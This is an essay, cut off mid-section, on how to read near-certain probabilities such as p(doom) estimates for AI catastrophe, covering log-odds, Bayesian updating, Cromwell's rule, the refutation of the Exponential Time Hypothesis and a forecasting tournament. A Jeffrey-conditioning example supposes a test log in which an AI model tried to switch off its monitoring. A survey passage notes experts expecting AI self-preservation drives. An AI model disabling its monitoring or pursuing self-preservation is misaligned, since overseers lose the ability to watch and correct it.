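# Near-certain probabilities in forecasts of unprecedented AI outcomes

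## What a near-certain probability says about an event that has never happened

A near-certain probability is one below about 1% or above about 99%, including exactly 0% and 100%. Forecasters give such probabilities even for events that have never happened, and the best-known examples concern artificial intelligence. Researchers use p(doom) as shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

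Published estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity range from almost 0% to almost 100%. In 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* listed less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and 99.999999% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville. In October 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun was still not worried "at all" about this outcome. Most public estimates fall between these two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who also said that anyone giving such numbers is making "a wild guess".

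These people can all see much the same public evidence, and none of them has past AI catastrophes to count. It is puzzling, then, that one puts the probability below one in ten thousand and another considers the outcome almost certain.

Some of the gap comes from people answering different questions. PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that definitions of doom vary and that many people give no time horizon. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked for a probability, and Yampolskiy asked over what timeframe. The host offered a hundred years, and Yampolskiy then argued about what follows if someone builds superintelligence. A person who doubts that anyone will build it soon could accept his argument and still give a low number. But experts also disagree about what advanced AI would be like. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential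 Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating future AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About half of the respondents expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the proportions are rough.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two common meanings of "probability" before reviewing 67 published claims about existential hazards. On the frequency view, a probability comes from repeating something many times and counting the results. On the subjective view, it is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something, whether or not anyone could repeat it and count the results.

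Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every p(doom) is a subjective probability. The formal theory requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with each other, so someone who gives rain a 30% chance has to give dry weather 70%. Beard and colleagues ask people to also give their reasons, so that others can challenge or update the number.

Critics think the reasons for such probabilities are missing. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with the chance of rain or of dying in a plane crash, for which there are long records. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They are right that a number has no authority by itself. But their complaint applies to 0.01% as much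 as to 99.99%, and refusing to state a number does not avoid the problem, because a government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the probability were low.

A single number also leaves out how much evidence lies behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) describes a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides nobody has seen. Judging by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But the true chance could be as low as 1 in 6, if the hidden sides are all blank, or as high as 4 in 6, if they all have stars. The roll is random, but most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides.

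Lohn suggests splitting a judgement into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. A probability of 25% can then stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, from someone who claims to know the odds, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, from someone who knows almost nothing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly observes that at AI labs, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent.

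A near-certain number is harder to read as a statement of ignorance. The arithmetic permits it (0.0000001, 0.0009999 and 0.999 also work out at 1 in 10,000), but it would be strange for a forecaster who had no idea to report 0.01%.

### Odds and log-odds

Odds are a better scale than percentages for comparing near-certain probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so in base 10, an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by ten.

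| Probability | Percentage | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | −6.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | 1 to 999,999,999 | −9.0 |

A drop from 1% to 0.01% divides the odds by about a hundred, while a drop from 50% to 49% only lowers them from 1 to about 0.96. Both drops are about one percentage point, so they look nearly the same on a chart running from 0 to 100.

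The top of the scale mirrors the bottom, so 99% has log-odds of about +2 and 99.99% about +4. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, Axios as 99.99% and TechRadar as 99.999999%, while the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast said "99.99 and many more nines percent". The odds run from 99 to 1 up to about a hundred million to 1, a factor of about a million, though in ordinary conversation these figures pass for one opinion. For comparison, Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Those odds differ by a factor of about 330.

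### How evidence moves the odds

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant.

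Suppose some evidence is 100 times more probable if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who began at 1 in 2 moves to 99%, and someone who began at 1 in 100 moves to about even odds. Someone who began at 1 in 10,000 moves only to about 1%, and someone who began at 1 in a billion moves to 1 in ten million, which most people would still call zero. Each of them has moved by +2 in base-10 log-odds. Someone who began at exactly zero doesn't move, because zero times anything is zero. This is the reason for Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true.

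The formula can also be used to work out how much evidence a near-certain probability requires. To get from even odds to a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a person needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000 against it. Four independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were ten times as probable in a world where no catastrophe is coming. Getting from even odds to 99.999999% would take eight pieces of the same strength in favor of catastrophe. Independence matters because four versions of one argument provide little more evidence than one.

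Forecasters don't have to start from even odds. They should give a claim with many rivals, such as that one particular lottery ticket will win, a low probability before any evidence comes in. But they then need to defend their choice of starting probability. Beard and colleagues note that in most of science the starting probability hardly matters, because researchers can keep updating it with evidence. Evidence about existential risk is sparse, so the starting probability affects the final estimate much more.

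### What remains without a count

When an event has no precedent, forecasters lack the most familiar source of probabilities. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no usable reference class, though they grant that this is a matter of degree. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

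Other evidence can support a probability estimate when there are no past events to count. Asteroids are the best example. Nobody has directly observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones, and they can extrapolate to the large ones from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate but treat it as an exception, because an asteroid is a purely physical system.

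Beard and colleagues describe how researchers have tried to estimate the probability of unprecedented events in other fields. Some extrapolate from smaller events, assuming for instance that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but not negligible. Others break the event into steps that have precedents. For example, they estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Near misses can also provide evidence when there are few recorded events.

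It is unclear how far such methods can be trusted. Two sets of authors applied the same step-by-step model to the same influenza research, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The steps in that model had precedents. The steps to an AI catastrophe probably have fewer, and forecasters rely more on argument. Yampolskiy, for example, compares lasting control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Physics rules out perpetual motion, so an extremely low probability for a working machine is well supported. The analogy supports a similarly low probability for lasting control only if something comparable to a physical law prevents it.

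### What a quiet record can show

A record without any events is also evidence, though weaker than it feels. If an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any larger *p* would give a run of *n* trials without the event a probability below 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular adverse event. After 300 operations without the event, a surgeon can put the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability at about 1%.

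No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for roughly 80 years, which gives an upper limit on the risk of 3/80, or about 4% a year. A 4% annual risk would add up to nearly one chance in three over a decade. Lowering the limit to 0.01% a year by counting alone would take 30,000 years without nuclear use.

Treating the limit as a best estimate leads to the opposite mistake, overestimating the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of evidence on drug safety, warns that the rule can suggest higher rates for unobserved side effects than the true ones. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting all the available information into the starting probability, because deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later calculations. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula that starts with every rate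 equally probable, gives a probability of 1 in 82, or about 1.2%, for the next year after eighty years without the event. A much lower estimate requires information from outside the count.

The trials must also be comparable, and someone must have been able to notice the event. When a trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and in how many patients for how long. With AI, it is hard to find any trials at all. A year in which nobody has a superintelligent system does not test whether people can control one, so a long run of such years puts no useful limit on the risk. Extinction adds a further problem, which Beard and colleagues discuss as the "anthropic shadow". If extinction had happened, nobody would be here to read the record, so survivors will find no extinction in their past however high the risk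 was.

### Three meanings of "zero"

A forecaster who puts a risk at zero may mean that it is impossible, that it is too small to bother with, or that it rounds down to zero. Each of these claims needs a different reply.

LeCun's position on the risk has appeared in print as "effectively zero", as less than 0.01%, and as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". None of these means the outcome is impossible. "Less than 0.01%" covers both 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20 billion, and the comparison with nuclear war gives an upper limit only to readers who already have a probability for nuclear war. Not being worried "at all" describes an attitude to the risk without giving a number.

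Whether a risk is too small to bother with depends on the stakes and the cost of a precaution. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to over 800,000 expected deaths. Few people who believed that number would ignore it, though the calculation is only as reliable as the probability it uses.

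A near-certain probability may just be a rounded number, and this is probably common. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks that included superforecasters, people selected for their excellent records in earlier tournaments. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and Narayanan and Kapoor described their 25th percentile on the published graph as "visually indistinguishable from zero". Rounded to the nearest whole percent, the median is also zero, as is any other probability below 0.5%. Both 1 in 250 and 1 in a billion would therefore be reported as zero, although their odds differ by a factor of about four million.

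"One hundred percent" is ambiguous in the same way. If lasting control of superintelligence is impossible, as Yampolskiy says, then the probability of eventually losing control of it, once it exists, is exactly 1. The published probabilities of catastrophe are slightly lower, leaving a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million that things turn out well.

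## Cromwell's rule and its exceptions

Cromwell's rule is named after a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in August 1650, asking its leaders to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Dennis Lindley turned the plea into advice about probability. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces the best-known version, from his book *Making Decisions*. Lindley thought it absurd that someone who gives a claim zero probability will never respond to any data in its favour. He advised giving a small probability, such as one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese. If the probability were zero, even an army of astronauts "returning with samples of the said cheese" would make no difference.

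Lindley, in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, put it more mildly, suggesting that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable".

### Why zero and one do not move

A starting probability of zero can't rise, because multiplying zero odds by a likelihood ratio leaves them at zero. A starting probability of 1 can't fall, because it gives the opposite claim a probability of zero. If someone is certain of a claim and then sees something the claim rules out, Bayes' theorem gives them no new probability, even though the observation proves them wrong. Their odds are infinite and the likelihood ratio is zero, so the product is undefined.

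Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, compares a musician who identifies the composer of a piece ten times out of ten with a drunk who correctly predicts ten coin tosses. The data are the same, but most people would believe the musician and suspect that the drunk was lucky. Guessing produces ten successes about once in 1,024 attempts, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a perfect ability is 1,024. An initial probability of 50% that the musician has the ability rises to 99.9%. An initial probability of 1 in a million for the drunk rises to about 1 in 1,000, and ten more correct calls would bring it to about even odds. An initial probability of zero for the drunk would stay at zero however long the streak lasted.

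The table shows how independent pieces of evidence change different starting probabilities, if each piece is ten times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false.

| Starting probability | After three pieces | After six pieces | After nine pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% |
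| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²¹ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Tiny probabilities that obey the rule

A probability of 10⁻³⁰ satisfies Cromwell's rule, but the table suggests that it is hardly better than zero. Thirty independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would bring it to even odds, but in practice it would be very hard to find that many.

Stronger evidence doesn't help much either, because evidence can be misleading. If there is at least a one-in-a-million chance that a hoax or a broken instrument would produce the same observation when the claim is false, the likelihood ratio can't exceed a million. Raising a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to even odds would then take at least five such observations with no common source of error. Similarly, if pranksters had a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping cheese into the sample boxes of Lindley's astronauts, a person who began with a one-in-a-million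 probability that the moon is made of cheese would end at only about 1%.

Some probabilities this small are reasonable, though. The probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin produce one particular sequence is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and nobody should round it up to one in a million. Evidence can also easily change that probability. If a clerk who makes a mistake in one report out of a thousand writes down the sequence, a reader should be about 99.9% confident in it, because a clerk who had made a mistake would almost certainly have written down some other wrong sequence. A yes-or-no claim about the world has only one alternative, so a mistaken report is much more likely to assert that particular claim.

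Cromwell's rule excludes very few bad forecasts because it only prohibits probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Yampolskiy's 99.999999% for catastrophe complies with it, and so does any nonzero figure below LeCun's 0.01%. Whether such numbers are reasonable depends on the evidence behind them and on the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Some people also set a fixed minimum probability when pooling forecasts, but that is a separate practice and has to be justified separately.

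### Regularity and the betting argument

Philosophers call their version of the rule regularity: every possibility must have a probability above zero. The 1955 argument for it concerns bets. Treat a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that someone whose prices break the laws of probability can end up with a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

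Someone who assigns a possible event a probability of zero should be willing to give away a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. They then can't gain anything and might lose £1. Abner Shimony, in *Coherence and the Axioms of Confirmation* (1955), and John Kemeny, in *Fair Bets and Inductive Probabilities* (1955), wanted prices that rule out this position as well as guaranteed losses. Philosophers now call their requirement strict coherence. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, a person can meet it only by giving every outcome a probability above zero.

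This is a weak argument against someone who firmly assigns the event zero probability. They give the ticket away because they see no chance of having to pay, so the possible loss will worry only someone who already doubts that the probability is zero. Strict coherence also has little practical effect, since a seller can satisfy it by charging 10⁻³⁰ pounds for the ticket.

David Lewis gave a better reason, close to Lindley's, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). A person who starts by giving a claim zero probability and learns by Bayes' theorem will refuse to believe it, whatever the evidence. Lewis required regularity only of initial probabilities, the ones a reasonable person would have before seeing any evidence, so his requirement does not rule out probabilities reaching zero later.

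Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), arguing that zero and one should not count as probabilities at all. On the log-odds scale, the distance between two probabilities is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other. Zero and one lie at minus and plus infinity, so reaching either would take infinite evidence. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same argument about claims that depend on observation.

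The change of scale doesn't settle the matter by itself. On the ordinary scale, 0 and 1 are just the endpoints, and the mathematics requires them because the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 1. Yudkowsky acknowledged that giving them up would mean rederiving some standard theorems. The useful part of the argument is that anyone who claims certainty about the world should be able to say what evidence led them to it, and no ordinary observation is strong enough.

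### Possible outcomes with probability zero

The best objections to regularity come from cases with infinitely many outcomes. Alan Hájek's *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) discusses random choices from uncountable sets, such as the exact point where a dart lands on a line. Fewer than two points can have a probability above 1/2, fewer than three can have one above 1/3, and so on, so all the points with positive probability could be put in a numbered list. But no numbered list can include every point on a line, so most points must have a probability of exactly zero, even though the dart could land on any of them.

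One reply is to allow infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than 1/*n* for every positive whole number *n*. Each point on the line could have an infinitesimal probability. Lewis took this view and said that there were too few ordinary real numbers for this purpose.

Timothy Williamson tries to block that reply in *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* (2007). He considers a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Call the probability that every toss lands heads *x*. For this to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and then all the later tosses must land heads too. The later tosses are also an infinite sequence of fair tosses and differ from the whole sequence only in starting a second later, so Williamson argues that their probability of all landing heads must also be *x*. This gives *x* = *x*/2, and the only solution is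 zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

The main question is whether the two sequences must have the same probability. Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers, who developed a theory of infinitesimal probability, deny this in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (2018). "All heads from the second toss" doesn't require the first toss to land heads, so on their theory it is twice as probable as "all heads from the first toss". The drawback is that two sequences of tosses that differ only in their starting time can have different probabilities.

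Kenny Easwaran objects to infinitesimals for other reasons in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014). People want them to distinguish extremely improbable events from impossible ones, since ordinary probability assigns zero to both. Easwaran replies that the full mathematical model already distinguishes them, because it includes a set of possible outcomes as well as their probabilities. "The dart lands exactly in the middle" contains one outcome and "the dart lands in two places at once" contains none, though both have probability zero. Easwaran adds that infinitesimals make far more distinctions than anyone's actual beliefs do.

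Infinitesimals also do little to serve Lewis's own purpose. Infinitesimal odds multiplied by a million, or by any other finite likelihood ratio, are still infinitesimal. Someone who began with such a probability for the green cheese would be as unmoved by the astronauts as someone who began at zero.

So regularity probably fails as a universal law, and an event with probability zero is not always impossible. But this does not justify a forecaster in assigning zero to an AI catastrophe. The dart has zero probability of hitting any given point because it could land on uncountably many points. "AI causes human extinction by 2100" has only two outcomes, yes and no, and the mathematics does not require either to have probability zero.

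### Certainty about evidence

Standard Bayesian updating makes the evidence certain. When someone updates on evidence E, their new probability for any claim is their old probability for that claim given E. Their new probability for E is therefore P(E given E), which is 1, and it stays at 1 through every later update. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky's argument that nobody reaches 1 by finite steps, but standard updating treats E as infinitely strong evidence for itself, so the step to 1 is infinite.

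For a coin that landed heads in front of five witnesses, the simplification does no harm. It can do harm when the evidence is a blurred photograph or a half-remembered conversation. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey described someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. The person comes away more confident that it is green, but there is no statement about the cloth that they have become certain of. Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If experience moves the probability of E to *q*, the new probability of a claim C should be:

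*new P(C) = P(C given E) × q + P(C given not-E) × (1 − q)*

Suppose a reviewer reads a damaged log from a test of an AI model. Let E be the claim that the model tried to switch off its monitoring, and C the claim that it would do so again in ordinary use. The reviewer gives C a probability of 60% if E is true and 10% if it is false. After reading the log, they are 90% sure of E, so Jeffrey's rule puts C at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%. Standard updating would round the 90% up to 100% and give 60%.

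The difference grows if the reviewer later finds that the log may have come from another model. Under Jeffrey's rule, they can lower the probability of E to 5%, which reduces the probability of C to 12.5%. Under standard updating, E already has a probability of 1, which later evidence can't lower. Standard updating is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which *q* is 1.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine *q*, and someone who makes two such changes in a different order can get different probabilities. The order doesn't matter if they record each experience as a likelihood ratio instead of a final probability. The rule also can't raise a probability from zero. If C began at zero, its probability is zero both given E and given not-E, so the formula gives zero for any *q*.

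### The exemption for logical truths

The usual version of Cromwell's rule exempts statements that are logically true or false. *Cromwell's Law*, a page from Understanding Uncertainty, a University of Cambridge project on risk, exempts only those that logic can *show* to be true or false. The two versions differ on open problems in mathematics, because a conjecture is already true or false even if nobody knows which.

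*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) gives the example of a car passing with the licence plate 7614829. A friend, who is only guessing, offers a bet at 10 to 1 that the number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. The answer is already determined, but hardly anyone can work it out on the spot. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime, which makes the bet look bad. But this number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability that it is prime to about 24% and makes the bet a good one. Someone who allowed only probabilities of 0 and 1 would have no way to decide whether to take it.

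This reasoning breaks the ordinary laws of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1. A person would have to know every theorem to obey them fully. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues worked out a less demanding standard and described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before there is a proof either way, then revises them as proofs arrive. In the limit, the algorithm follows a version of Cromwell's rule for mathematics, giving a probability above zero to every statement that the axioms don't refute.

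In *For Bayes*, Crocker would abolish the exemption for logical truths, because beings who make mistakes can't be certain even of simple logic. This seems right as a description of people, but the remaining doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 is too small to affect any decision, so assigning it a probability of 1 does no harm. The exemption does harm when someone extends it from proofs they can check to conjectures they merely find convincing, or from a theorem to claims about the world. A theorem about all computer programs can be practically certain, but whether a real AI system meets the theorem's assumptions is an empirical question.

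### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture that experts took seriously for 27 years, illustrates this. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to find out whether any assignment of true or false to *n* variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition mentions three variables, for example "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps.

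Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that nobody can do much better. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest inputs, for some constant *c* above zero. Under the strong version, SETH, the best possible time gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as the puzzle's conditions get longer. SETH implies ETH, which implies P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

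Experts were not equally confident in all of these conjectures. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) reports that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, in a published list of estimated likelihoods for conjectures in the field, put P ≠ NP at only 80%. To be consistent, he could give ETH no more than 80%, because ETH implies P ≠ NP. His probability for SETH had to be lower still, because he said in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that he believed it was false, and that this was a minority opinion.

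Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, was much surer than Williams that P ≠ NP. In a 2018 post on his blog, Computational Complexity, he described Williams's 20% probability for P = NP as "nearly 20% too high", which implies a probability close to zero. He was more cautious about SETH. In an earlier post, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he wrote that "we can't be completely confident" in such strong assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

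None of these people was careless to give a high probability without a proof. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) warned against "too much skepticism" about open problems and agreed with Scott Aaronson's remark that in another science P ≠ NP would already count as a law of nature. Decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms are evidence that there aren't any.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH, and Anthropic published its own refutation within about a day. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm runs in a time whose exponent is proportional to *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*). This exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any positive constant *c*, the algorithm takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. The algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length.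 ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, but P ≠ NP is still open.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no experiment with real inputs could have shown any advantage for this algorithm. All the practical experience of 3-SAT being hard was therefore compatible with ETH being false, and it was weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seemed.

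Failed attempts are also weak evidence if few people tried. After OpenAI's AI refuted a different conjecture, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress on it. People who are nearly certain that something is true don't spend years looking for a counterexample. They then become surer because no one has found one, though that is partly because they haven't looked hard.

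### How far to trust a machine-checked proof

OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". This is reasonable as a claim about the steps, because Lean would accept a false proof only if its small core checking program had a fault or the proof relied on an extra assumption that nobody had noticed.

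Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that people still have to check this. For example, a formal version of "3-SAT has a fast algorithm" that counted steps but allowed unlimited work within a single step would be trivially true. A valid proof of it would pass every check but have no bearing on ETH.

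Statements about running time are especially prone to this kind of mistake. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) uses the example of a classic theorem on randomised algorithms. The probabilistic core of the proof is the hard part on paper, but it is not too difficult to put into Lean. The proof also relies on the fact that a computer can combine a few simple operations in a reasonable time. Fortnow finds this so obvious that he left it out of an earlier written account, but it is very complicated to formalise, so it would be tempting to formalise only the mathematical core.

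Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release with a file that lists its twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each one. A reader can check the translation by reading those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Szeider did this for ETH and found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound on the running time. The weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH, but the exact bound in OpenAI's paper needs separate support.

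A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a check can change the odds. Someone is 99% confident in ETH, so their odds that it is false are 1 to 99. They think that if ETH is false, AI had a 1 in 10 chance of producing a Lean-approved refutation by now. If ETH is true, they think there was still a 1 in 10,000 chance of one, through a badly translated statement or a software fault. A Lean-approved refutation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raises the odds that ETH is false to about 10 to 1. If someone competent then reads the formal statement and finds it correct, and this cuts the chance of a spurious refutation to 1 in a million, the odds rise to about 1,000 to 1.

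A person who had started at exactly 100% for ETH would stay at 100% despite all of this. However many checks accumulated, they would have to conclude that Lean was faulty or that the statement was wrong.

The actual evidence is stronger than in the example, because it doesn't all depend on Lean. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs for people to read, and Computational Complexity called it "safe to assume" that ETH was finished, although Fortnow had not verified the proof himself. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Proofs like these also help people understand the result, but a reader can be almost certain that a theorem is true before anyone fully understands why. The page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has a label saying that humans understand "some parts"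 of it.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend replacing ETH with an older, weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent from *L*, the length of the input, to a smaller power such as *L*⁰·⁹⁹. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by less than that, so they don't refute the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that depended on ETH still hold under the weaker hypothesis with only a slight loss. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproven, and their paper discusses which still weaker hypotheses could replace it if it turns out to be false.

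## How the way of asking changes the extreme probabilities people give

Elicitation is the process of getting a probability from a person. Someone writes a question, chooses a scale for the answers and perhaps supplies examples. The respondent then forms a judgement, rounds it and writes it down. Each of these steps can change the recorded number, and the change can be very large near 0%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

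The clearest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' 0.38% for human extinction from AI. It ran from June to October. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

Participants first gave forecasts in private. They then discussed the questions in teams, initially with only their own group and later in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants for accuracy, so the organisers offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting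 Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9%.

The table shows the medians for extinction, along with those from a survey of the public. The experts' figure for AI comes from the AI specialists among them.

| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
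| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X", after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Four months of argument did little to bring AI experts and superforecasters to agreement on the probability of extinction from AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that the experts had started at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' odds were still about 8 times the superforecasters' at the end, compared with about 13 times at the start. In the published paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially moved the other.

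Some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters may come from recruitment. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out far more often. Better forecasting skill doesn't obviously explain the gap, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

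### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison. When they answered in percentages, their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so Karger wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the tournament that it couldn't have learned by surveying people online.

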